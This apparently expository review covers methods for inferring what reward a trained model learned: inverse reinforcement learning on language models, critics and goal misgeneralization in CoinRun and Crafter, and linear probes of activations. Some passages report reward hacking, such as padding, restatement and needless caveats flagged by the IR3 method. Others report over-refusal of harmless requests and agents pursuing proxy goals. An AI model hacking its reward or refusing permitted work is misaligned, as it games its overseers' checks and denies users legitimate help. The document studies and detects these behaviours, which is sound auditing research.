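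Log-ratios can still help locate what matters in a response. Rafailov and colleagues altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The log-ratios picked out the altered tokens, though the researchers only illustrated this on individual examples and did not measure accuracy. *RED* (2024) notes that the same total reward can be divided among tokens in different ways without changing the optimal policy, and that direct preference optimisation can implicitly learn any such division. The tokens with the largest log-ratios also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) found only limited overlap between the top fifth during training and the top fifth at the end.

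### Three studies with a known training reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to produce less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. To infer a reward, they used 1,500 sentences from the Jigsaw collection of online comments to fit a linear layer on top of a frozen base model to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text.

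On 500 further sentences, the inferred rewards identified toxicity with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels rather than with the training reward. Both inferred rewards were slightly more accurate than the training reward itself, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The experiment also contrasted toxic with non-toxic text from the start, so it provides little evidence about whether the method could find an objective nobody suspected.

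The researchers saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. In a simpler test with one-adjective sentences, the inferred reward's rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40, although its recall was over 90%.

They also checked behaviour by training new models on the inferred rewards. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the smaller model's toxicity rate was 12.38% before training, 6.71% after training with the original reward and 6.15% with the inferred one. For the larger model, the rates were 23.65%, 22.16% and 22.29%. The larger model's similar rates are weak evidence of recovery, since the original reward had barely changed its behaviour. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the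 smaller model dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to the pairs that an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They trained four kinds of small model against a toxicity classifier and collected 20,000 pairs for each. One version of their method finds the difficult pairs using toxicity labels, and another uses small differences in score. The table compares both with ordinary maximum-entropy inference for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. F1 and AUC measure how well the inferred reward separates preferred from other text, and higher is better. The distance measures how far the inferred reward's scores are from the training reward's after removing differences of scale and overall level, and lower is better.

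| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight, using labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight, using score differences | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was further from the training reward than the ordinary method, although the paper's text describes the classifier's distance as the smallest. A likely reason is that focusing on difficult pairs can improve classification while distorting the scores. Ordinary maximum-entropy inference trains a classifier to identify which response came from the trained model, and its scores approach the log-ratio with enough data and a flexible enough scorer.

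Patel and colleagues also prove that their extra constraints leave fewer candidate rewards. This makes the inferred reward less ambiguous but, as the last row shows, not necessarily closer to the true one. Their method did better than ordinary inference on behaviour. Retraining a model on the rewards inferred by their method reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for ordinary inference and 4% for the true reward.

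In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. They trained a network to tell the trained model's response apart from four baseline responses to the same prompt. The probability that response i of the five is the trained model's is proportional to π_E(i)/π₀(i), where π_E is the trained model and π₀ the baseline. The network's scores, learned from samples alone, therefore estimate the log of this ratio up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

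They tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between inferred and training rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two ranked 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs the same way. To compare behaviour, they trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the original's 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

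In a comparison with other methods, the new model closed about half of the KL divergence between the baseline and the original trained model, but recovered about 94% of the gain in true reward. Direct preference optimisation, using the original model's responses as the preferred ones, did slightly better on both measures. Beigi and colleagues accept the slightly worse results because their method produces a separate reward network whose parts they can examine.

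Researchers split a network's score into contributions from many features and looked for features that were unusually active on known examples of hacking. For a model biased towards long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. Across three kinds of hacking, the combined contribution of the flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the flawed reward itself.

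### Is explaining the change enough?

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour, but they say their method only needs a reward that "faithfully explains" how training changed the model, not the exact one used in training.

This is right for comparing responses to the same prompt, because the unknown prompt term cancels, and for retraining the same starting model, because the term adds equally to every response. The reply also has practical support. When Beigi and colleagues retrained models with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

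An explanation of how training changed a model doesn't show which parts of the change the designer wanted. Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to tell them apart, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. The explanation also leaves out anything the starting model already did. If the starting model often flattered users and training left this unchanged, the log-ratio for flattery would be zero.

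Comparisons between prompts are less safe. Beigi and colleagues flag a feature when its average contribution on hacked examples is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. If the hacked examples have different prompts from the rest, the arbitrary prompt term can affect this comparison. A simple safeguard would be to subtract each feature's average over baseline responses to the same prompt.

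The reply can also fail when the starting model changes. Some methods steer a model by multiplying its token probabilities by the ratio of a trained model's probabilities to those of the model it was trained from. Suppose a new model begins with "very" half the time, as before, but follows it with "good" only 1% of the time. Applying the ratios from the example token by token raises the probability of "very bad" from 49.5% to about 63%, because the ratio for "very" comes from a model that was likely to follow it with "good". The best policy for the new model would give "very bad" a probability of about 49%, which is also the result of applying the ratio to whole responses and rescaling once.

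Strong optimisation is also a problem, because it can lead a model to responses that the data never covered. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) inferred a distribution over rewards instead of a single one, and updated it over five rounds of data. A model retrained on the average reward after the first round avoided toxic words but drifted off topic, repeated itself and broke off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, the responses stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Ambiguity may not be the only cause of the first-round failures, since that reward was inferred from only a fifth of the data and was also less accurate.

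## What critics of game-playing agents have shown

An accurate critic reveals more about the training reward than behaviour does, but a trained critic may not be accurate. Researchers have studied critics' accuracy most closely in video games. In CoinRun, one critic responded sensibly to coins and hazards, while another gave the coin almost no weight. Neither agent had received any shaping reward. Experiments that isolate the effect of shaping on a critic are much harder to find.

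### A critic that tracked the task

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a randomly generated level, avoids saws, enemies and lava, and finishes by collecting a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward, so if it is worth 1, the value of a state is the agent's probability of getting the coin, reduced a little for delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, a value of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of getting the coin on the next step, or certainty of getting it in about 50 steps.

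In 2020, a group of researchers trained an agent on this game for about two billion steps and examined how its critic arrived at its estimates. They applied an attribution method called *integrated gradients* to one of the network's middle layers. Let a be the activations in that layer and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. A crude method would multiply each activation by the slope of F, meaning how fast F changes as that activation changes. Integrated gradients first averages the slope along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

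attribution = a × (average slope of F between 0 and a)

The attributions then add up to F(a) − F(0). For example, suppose F multiplies two activations and both equal 1. The crude method attributes 1 to each activation, for a total of 2, but F is 1. The average slope is 0.5 for each, so the attributions correctly add up to 1.

The researchers combined the layer's 32 channels into a few features and labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. They found features for coins, saws and enemies. Coins mostly raised the critic's estimate and hazards mostly lowered it.

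The same method explained some of the critic's mistakes. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85% because the saw feature responded to the agent itself, which was crouching against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

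To test their labels, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
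| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the type of failure it was expected to increase. However, the edited agent could still partly see saws. When the researchers left the network unedited and made saws invisible in the game, saws caused failures in 32.20% of levels, more than after the edit.

The edits changed behaviour because this agent's actor and critic share every layer except the last. The actor could therefore also use the features that the researchers found by studying the critic. If the two had been separate networks, removing a feature from the critic after training would not have changed the agent's actions.

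Attribution can be an unreliable guide to an agent's goals when two objects always appear together. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimates in training. The researchers suggested that this could explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign.

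They also trained agents on fixed sets of levels. With only 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly throughout each one, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. With 100,000 training levels, agents completed more than 99% of both the training levels and new ones.

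Two of the researchers judged that they could interpret, on average, about 20% of a network's features after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. Their judgements were subjective, and they could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on. Still, the countdown shows that a critic can be very accurate in training without any recognisable representation of the coin.

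### The same game with the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin was always beside the wall at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to a random place without changing the reward function, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably.

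The researchers then compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. In training, a critic that responded to the wall would have predicted the reward just as well as one that responded to the coin.

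Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor and the critic, which had seemed to make the same mistake, had learned different things. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent entered the wall. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

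As with cell 4 in the corridor, the peak in value beside the wall need not mean that the agent should stop there, because in training one more move to the right usually brought the coin. The agent didn't turn back after passing through the wall, even though the critic's estimate had fallen, and this is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

The agent's training makes this mismatch less surprising. The actor chooses moves without using the critic's estimates, and training never included the far side of a wall, so nothing had made the actor's moves match the critic's estimates there. The critic's low estimates there may also reflect unfamiliar images more than any preference for the wall. This is an inference, but it is a reason to trust a critic less the more a test differs from training.

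A forum commenter accepted that the agent was heading for the end of the level but questioned some of the interpretability work. One of the game's two versions shows the agent's speed as grey squares in the corner of the image. According to the comment, the network under study had trained with these squares, but the altered levels lacked them. The test images therefore differed from the training images in more than the coin's position.

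The commenter's other points concerned attribution. The researchers had used the altered levels both to choose the most important features and to calculate the attributions, so they could have discarded a coin feature with a weak effect before calculating its attribution. A low attribution could also mean either that the earlier layers responded less to the coin or that the later layers gave that response less weight. Looking at the images that activate a feature most can also exaggerate how much it depends on coins. These points don't explain why the agent ran past the coin, but they weaken claims about exactly what the critic had lost.

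Agents can also behave as if they had received a bonus that was never part of their reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

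*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar agent that earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but gave no reward. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes collected far fewer shields once the monsters were gone.

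An observer who didn't know the rewards might infer an auxiliary bonus for keys or shields. Neither experiment examined a critic, but an accurate one would have valued holding a key or a shield more highly during training, because both helped the agent earn reward later. These cases and the permeable wall show that a wrong goal, or a critic that disagrees with its actor, isn't enough evidence that reward shaping was the cause.

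### What the Crafter critic had learned

In the Crafter study, Naderi and colleagues trained an agent in Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of the game, with an added reward for changes in health. The study has no agent trained without this reward for comparison. They studied the agent's critic after 10 billion steps, when the agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode but collected a diamond in only about a third of episodes.

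The critic's estimate fell as the inventory filled, as described earlier. The agent had no memory, so its inventory was one of the few signs of what it had already achieved. To find out what else the critic had learned, the researchers took recorded states, changed one or two things in each, and checked whether the critic ranked the versions as an expert would. The last column shows roughly how often random rankings would have passed.

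| Concept | Ranking the critic had to produce | Success rate | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late state | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond | Diamond and iron pickaxe together beat the other three combinations | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron and stone pickaxe together beat the other three combinations | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe plant beats unripe plant | 99.31% | 50% |
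| Water | Nearby water adds most value when health and water are both low | 82.25% | 23% |
| Food | A nearby cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 83.24% | 23% |

The diamond and iron tests exclude states where the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe. In those states, removing its pickaxe might have raised the critic's estimate, because the estimate could have included the reward for making a new one. The tests used moments just before the agent first collected the diamond or iron, so they don't show that the critic could plan a route to a distant diamond. The researchers also replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent could still mine.

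The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory effect. The agent collected stone in practically every episode, so a simpler test based on this comparison would have misled an observer into thinking it had not learned how.

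A test's form also affects how much shaping would distort its result. Suppose a designer had added a potential of 1 for holding an iron pickaxe. An accurate critic's output would then fall by 1 in both states with a pickaxe, and the critic might fail the diamond test despite having learned the rule. The water and food tests would be safer against a potential that depends only on health and supplies, which cancels because each test compares a state with water or a cow to the same state without it. A similar diamond test would subtract the value a diamond adds without a pickaxe from the value it adds with a pickaxe. These points are inferred from the shaping identities, since the study did not vary the reward in these tests.

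### Why lava was free

Most of the episodes Naderi and colleagues recorded ended in lava, usually when the critic's estimate was negative. Because lava carried no penalty, a negative estimate meant that entering it had a higher estimated value than continuing. In the remaining 28% of these endings, the estimate did not favour lava, so the actor had made a mistake or was following a habit that the critic's output doesn't explain.

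The researchers explain the incentive with an agent that has full health and no achievements left. If it loses a health point and later regains it, it first loses 0.1 and then gains 0.1, but discounting makes the later gain worth less, so the total is negative, whereas lava gives 0.

Comparing this reward with potential-based shaping shows more precisely what went wrong. The comparison is an inference and not part of the study. Let h be the agent's health, from 0 to 9, and let the potential be 0.1h. If health changes by one point at a time, the two rewards for a step are:

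Crafter: 0.1h′ − 0.1h

Potential-based: 0.99 × 0.1h′ − 0.1h

Here h′ is health after the step, and 0.99 is the agent's discount factor. The potential must be 0 when an episode ends, so the potential-based version then subtracts 0.1 for each health point the agent has left, whereas Crafter subtracts nothing if the agent enters lava.

The table gives the discounted total of each reward for an agent with full health.

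| What the agent does | Crafter's health reward | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at full health forever | 0 | −0.9 |
| Loses one point now, regains it 25 steps later and then stays healthy | −0.022 | −0.9 |
| Loses one point now and another every 25 steps until it dies | −0.403 | −0.9 |
| Enters lava now | 0 | −0.9 |

Crafter's reward makes walking into lava as good as staying in perfect health, and better than any realistic future in which the agent gets hungry or hurt. Walking into lava has no advantage under the potential-based version, because nothing the agent does affects the total reward.

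The amounts are small, but so is the remaining task reward after discounting. In one illustrated episode, the agent had nearly every achievement by step 300 and found a diamond at step 610. Even if it had been certain at step 300 of finding that diamond, the discounted reward would have been only about 0.044, about as much as two of the brief losses in the second row subtract. A few expected injuries could therefore outweigh the agent's main remaining task.

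Some of the recorded figures fit this explanation. Lava saves the agent most when it has a lot of health and is about to lose it. Just before entering lava, 57.2% of agents had full health, and almost all were short of food, water or energy. Lava also ended 78.0% of the episodes in which the agent had collected a diamond, compared with 64.2% of other episodes. Under this explanation, agents with less left to gain should choose lava more often, although collecting a diamond may also leave them closer to lava.

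Correct potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive but made the critic harder to interpret. At step 300 in that episode, with full health, an accurate critic would have output about 0.044 − 0.9 = −0.856. Its estimates would have been negative for most of the later game, even though entering lava would have been worse, at −0.9. If ending an episode carries a penalty, a negative value is not evidence that the agent would do better to end it.

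Potential-based shaping would also not have given the agent a reason to stay alive once no task reward remained, since all four rows in the last column are equal. The penalty of 2 that Naderi and colleagues added for dying does give it a reason. A potential of 2 in every living state would also subtract 2 at death, but it would subtract 0.02 on every other step, so the agent would gain nothing by delaying death. The penalty has no such deductions on other steps, so it makes a later death better than an earlier one and changes the optimal policy, in this case towards what the designers presumably wanted.

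The penalty may not explain all of the agent's improvement at the hardest achievements. Both agents had trained for 10 billion steps, but the original agent's learning rate was still high because it was only a tenth of the way through a longer run, while the rate for the agent trained with the penalty had fallen to its final level. The researchers used one random seed for each agent. They did not examine the critic of the agent trained with the penalty, so it is unknown whether the penalty also changed the value estimates as the theory predicts.

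### Looking for a matched comparison

The cleanest test would be to train the same agent with and without shaping, hold everything else fixed, and compare the critics. A brief search of the literature found no study that did this.

The closest experiment used Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on versions with a second ball. In one version, only the first ball affected the reward. The agent gained 1 for getting it past the opponent and lost 1 for missing it. In the other, the agent also gained 1 each time it hit the second ball and lost 1 each time it missed it.

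The researchers measured how strongly each object in the image influenced the network, and called this influence attention. Attention went mostly to the first ball when the second had no reward, and shifted to the second when it had one. This pattern held across 50 agents in each version. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one that received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this.

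The second ball's reward is an auxiliary bonus, and it changed both the agents' goal and what their networks responded to. This result agrees with the theory but provides little evidence about critics, because Beylier and colleagues studied a layer that feeds both the actor and the critic and did not report the critic's output. The second ball also bounced off the opponent's paddle when it had no reward but passed through when it did, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in the results.

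Agents also kept some attention on the second ball when it gave no reward, and they sometimes chose to hit it. An observer who took any attention to an object as evidence of reward would have wrongly concluded that the second ball was rewarded.

Another of their experiments shows why a matched comparison has to hold the learning algorithm fixed. They trained four algorithms on the same reward in Breakout, a game in which the player clears bricks with a ball. Two of them, which learn Q-values from stored experience, produced agents that gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents from the two actor-critic algorithms. Changing the colour of the bricks ruined the Q-value agents' performance but barely affected the actor-critic agents.

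*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) is hard to use as evidence about shaping. Pandev compared five CoinRun agents, some of which received curiosity bonuses, and found that attention covered 37.6% of the image for one agent with a bonus and 28.1% for one without. But those two agents also used different algorithms. All five trained for only a million steps on ten levels, and the earlier CoinRun work found few interpretable features even after training on 100 levels. Pandev did not compare the critics' value estimates.

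The theory predicts what a matched comparison should show. Suppose a designer shapes CoinRun's reward with a potential equal to the fraction of the level the agent has covered, reset to 0 when the episode ends. If the agent always gets the coin after 200 steps, its values without shaping are 0.82 at the start, 0.91 halfway and 1 just before the coin. With shaping, they are 0.82, 0.41 and almost 0. Langosco and colleagues' comparison between stages of a level would therefore reverse, and an observer might conclude that the agent wanted to stay at the start. Their comparison between images with and without a coin would not change, because the agent's position, and so the potential, is the same in both. Researchers could test both predictions with an agent that takes little compute to train.

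### Two predictions in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the team of five agents that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, is the best-known agent with heavily shaped reward. It had a critic and a separate predictor of success at the task. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists a reward of 5 for winning, but 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks, 0.006 for each unit of gold, and −1 for a hero's death.

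The designers modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledged that the guarantees do not apply. One reason is that an agent kept the reward for gold even after it spent or lost the gold. Under potential-based shaping, it would have lost that reward along with the gold. The designers also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play, to stop the later game from dominating training. The health reward was closer to a potential than Crafter's. A hero lost 2 in reward when its health fell from full to none, and a further 1 when it died.

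The critic estimated the discounted total of all these rewards, so the weight it gave to winning depended heavily on the discount rate. The standard set-up for the team's smaller experiments discounted rewards over a time scale of 180 seconds, which made a win 20 minutes away worth about 0.006, the same as the reward for one unit of gold at the start of the game. With the final agent's time scale of 840 seconds, the same win was worth about 1.2. These calculations ignore the adjustments for teammates and opponents, but they show that a critic for this reward could be accurate while containing very little information about who would win.

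Berner and colleagues wanted to know what the agent expected to happen, so they trained a small network to predict the winner from the agent's internal state. They trained it much like a critic. If a 30-second segment of play included the end of the game, the target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Otherwise, the target was the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. The network is in effect an undiscounted value function for an unshaped reward of 1 for winning.

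In the first game of the final, the predicted chance of winning dropped about 5 minutes in, when the human team killed several of the agents' heroes. It reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after the agents killed three of the human team's heroes in a row. The designers also used the predictor to choose heroes before a match. They calculated the chance of winning for all 4.9 million pairs of teams and picked the hero with the best worst-case result. The shaped critic would have been less suitable for this, because it could have favoured heroes that collect gold quickly.

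The same project came close to providing the missing comparison. The researchers trained another agent with reward only for winning or losing. It learned more slowly but consistently beat a hand-written program, and it seemed to play worse early in games than late. They compared its skill with that of a shaped agent, but they did not compare the two agents' critics. They had also lengthened its discounting time scale from 180 seconds to an hour, so any difference between the critics could have come from the reward or the discounting.

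A prediction of winning still doesn't measure what an agent is trying to do. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for entering cell 3, the agent paces forever. A predictor of whether it will leave would output 0, while its critic would output about 1. The 0 alone could be misread as hopelessness and the 1 alone as success, but a reader with both numbers could tell that the agent expects plenty of reward from something other than the task.

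## What probes of internal activations have shown

A supervised probe learns to predict whatever quantity researchers choose, so a probe trained on task success can find task success in a network trained for something else. In the more informative studies, researchers also change the activations and check whether behaviour changes too. These studies show that some game agents use an internal record of where a target is, and that shifting a language model's activations in one direction makes it work more confidently. In the only experiment below that tests potential-based shaping directly, shaping made a task's hidden state easier to decode.

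### What a successful probe can mean

Suppose an agent in the corridor has a network with one unit for each of the four cells, and the current cell's unit is 1 while the others are 0. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With four weights, it can assign any number to each cell, so it can fit the task values or the values under any shaping reward equally well. A perfect fit would show that the activations encode the agent's cell, but it would give no information about the reward used in training.

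Now suppose the network has a single unit, whose activation is the cell's number. The best linear probe explains 99.8% of the variance in the task values, but only 52% of the variance in the values shaped with a potential of −2 in cell 1. The probe fits the task values better only because they rise almost linearly with the cell's number. An observer can't tell from this fit whether the network trained on the task reward alone, because a network trained on the shaped reward could have the same unit, since the shaped values also depend on position.

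Comparing probes for competing targets is still useful if the observer tests them in states where those targets diverge. For a shaped agent, the observer trains the same kind of probe on the task return, the full training return and the return from the bonus alone. The comparison is more informative if an untrained network, or one trained without the bonus, gives a different result.

The labels also depend on which policy is used to compute them. The corridor agent that paces forever to collect its bonus has a task return of 0 from every cell. If researchers instead label the cells with the best achievable task values, the four-unit probe will predict those labels perfectly, even though the agent never leaves.

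In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which researchers give each input an arbitrary but fixed label and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the four-unit network, selectivity is zero because the probe learns arbitrary numbers as accurately as it learns values.

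A probe's result also depends on the data used to fit it. Once the pacing agent has reached cells 3 and 4, it never sees the others, so the probe has only two values to fit, and a straight line can fit any two values exactly. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the agent's moves some other way, such as at random, while they collect activations. The result can also depend on when the activations are measured. Arghal and colleagues found that their maze-navigating language model's activations held broad spatial information and longer plans before it reasoned about a move, but mainly information about the next move afterwards.

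The strongest check on a probe is to shift the activations along the direction it uses and compare the effect with that of an equally large shift in a random direction. If the agent then acts as though the quantity the probe measures had changed, the network uses something that lies along that direction. This doesn't show that the quantity is a goal, because editing an agent's record of where the walls are would also change its route.

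### Cheese, keys and Pong

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agents ignored the coin, also trained a network to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines how this network represents the cheese.

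About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 with positive activations where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The swap changed the most likely move at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry some information about things other than the cheese's location.

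A much smaller edit, setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. The average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

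These results don't depend on a supervised probe's labels, and the interventions show that the network uses the cheese's location. But in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese only about 71% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. A probe for the cheese's location could be equally accurate whichever way the agent went, so it would not identify which goal the agent was pursuing in a particular maze.

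Later researchers studied a network with several targets in the game Heist, where the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to unlock the way to a gem, the only source of reward. The network used the same channels for every target, with a different level of activation for each. A linear probe on one of its convolutional layers identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. But because the order never changes, the probe could have identified the target just from which keys were still on the screen.

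The interventions provide stronger evidence. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. Areas the agent still had to visit had strongly negative activations, which rose towards zero as it collected each item. The researchers think adding a constant makes the activations resemble those of a later stage of the game. When they set the activations for one area to zero, the agent avoided that area.

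For most of an episode, a probe for the current target in this network would identify a key, although keys earn no reward. It would probably do the same if the designer had added a reward bonus for each key. Removing the locks should distinguish the two cases, because the keys would then be worth collecting only if they earned a bonus. But this agent still went to the blue key, apparently out of habit, so the test would have wrongly suggested a bonus.

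In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for an estimate of state value inside agents that played Pong. One of their methods used no reward labels and searched for a direction in the activations whose readings met consistency conditions that values should satisfy. This worked to some extent in the late layers of the critic, but in the policy network only a supervised probe found anything. The positions of the ball and paddles largely determine who will score next, so a supervised probe could combine them into an estimate that the policy network never makes. Dumas and colleagues present the work as an initial exploration.

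Training a probe without labels also doesn't remove the ambiguity that shaping creates. For example, the probe could reasonably be required to give a state a higher value under the trained policy than under a noisy copy of it. If a set of values meets this requirement, so does the same set with a potential subtracted, because the potential is the same for both policies.

### States represented and states visited

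In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built small tasks in which an observer knows exactly what an agent needs to remember. In the simplest, called parity, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It earns a reward of 1 if the full sequence contains an even number of 1s. The hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, so it has to keep track of the count.

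Allchin measured the agent's success rate as a share of the best achievable rate, and how much better a linear probe identified the hidden state than always guessing the most common one. Allchin also tested whether the same kind of network could learn the state when trained to predict it directly. The recurrent networks in the main experiments, which have a memory, could do so perfectly. If the probe failed after reinforcement learning, the network had the capacity to represent the state but had not learned to.

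On the parity task, agents trained with a weak algorithm did no better than random play, and the probe did no better than guessing. With a stronger algorithm, the agents reached about 80% of the best achievable rate, and the probe's accuracy was 13 to 20 percentage points above guessing. Allchin then added potential-based shaping, using the best achievable chance of success as the potential, and the probe's margin over guessing rose to 30 points. In a second task, where the agent tracks a number's remainder after division by three, the margin reached 35 points. Training the network directly to predict the state gave margins of 28 points on parity and 36 on the second task.

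The shaping formula leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so this is direct evidence that such shaping can change what a probe finds without changing optimal behaviour. The change was the opposite of the one expected from the corridor, where a critic shaped with the optimal values did not need to represent distance. However, Allchin probed the features that the policy uses, and a policy still needs information about the state to choose good actions.

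It is less clear why shaping helped on the parity task. Until the last symbol arrives, the best achievable chance of success is 0.75 whether the count is even or odd, because an agent that controls the last symbol can always correct the count and one that doesn't has a 50% chance. If the potential takes the number of remaining symbols into account, as the optimal value does, the shaping reward before the last symbol is the same for even and odd counts, so it gives no hint about the count. It may have helped by making the learning signal less noisy. In the remainder task, the shaping reward does give hints, because with one symbol left the chance of success is 0.75 from two of the remainders and 0 from the third. Allchin does not discuss these calculations, which are based on the tasks' rules.

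Allchin also compared probes trained on the agent's own play with probes trained on random play, using 153 randomly generated tasks. The agent's own play made some probes look better than they were. In ten tasks, the probe recovered the state well enough to pass on the agent's own play but failed on random play. In a counting task with five states, the probe achieved 0.48 of the possible improvement over guessing on the agent's own play, but only 0.26 on random play. The agent visited nearly all the states in both conditions, but some much more often than others.

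Agents could play poorly even when a probe could decode the state. In one task, the probe's margin was 62 points, but the agent reached only 41% of the best achievable success rate. In another, Allchin changed the activations to represent a different hidden state. Across five training runs, this produced the expected action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes of the same size. Two of the five agents apparently did not use the state that the probe had decoded. All of these probes decoded a task's state, not an agent's goal or values.

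### Probes for correct answers

For language models, a simple label for task success is whether the final answer is correct. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a probe instead of a critic during training, because a separate critic of the same size as the model roughly doubles the computing resources needed. They fitted a linear probe to the model's hidden states and a few measures of its uncertainty about each token.

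The model answers each question twice, and the probe uses the activations from one answer to predict the reward for the other. Predicting a reward from the same answer would bias training. On 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% after training with this method and 56.8% with a leading method that has no critic. The probe stayed accurate throughout training because the researchers kept refitting it.

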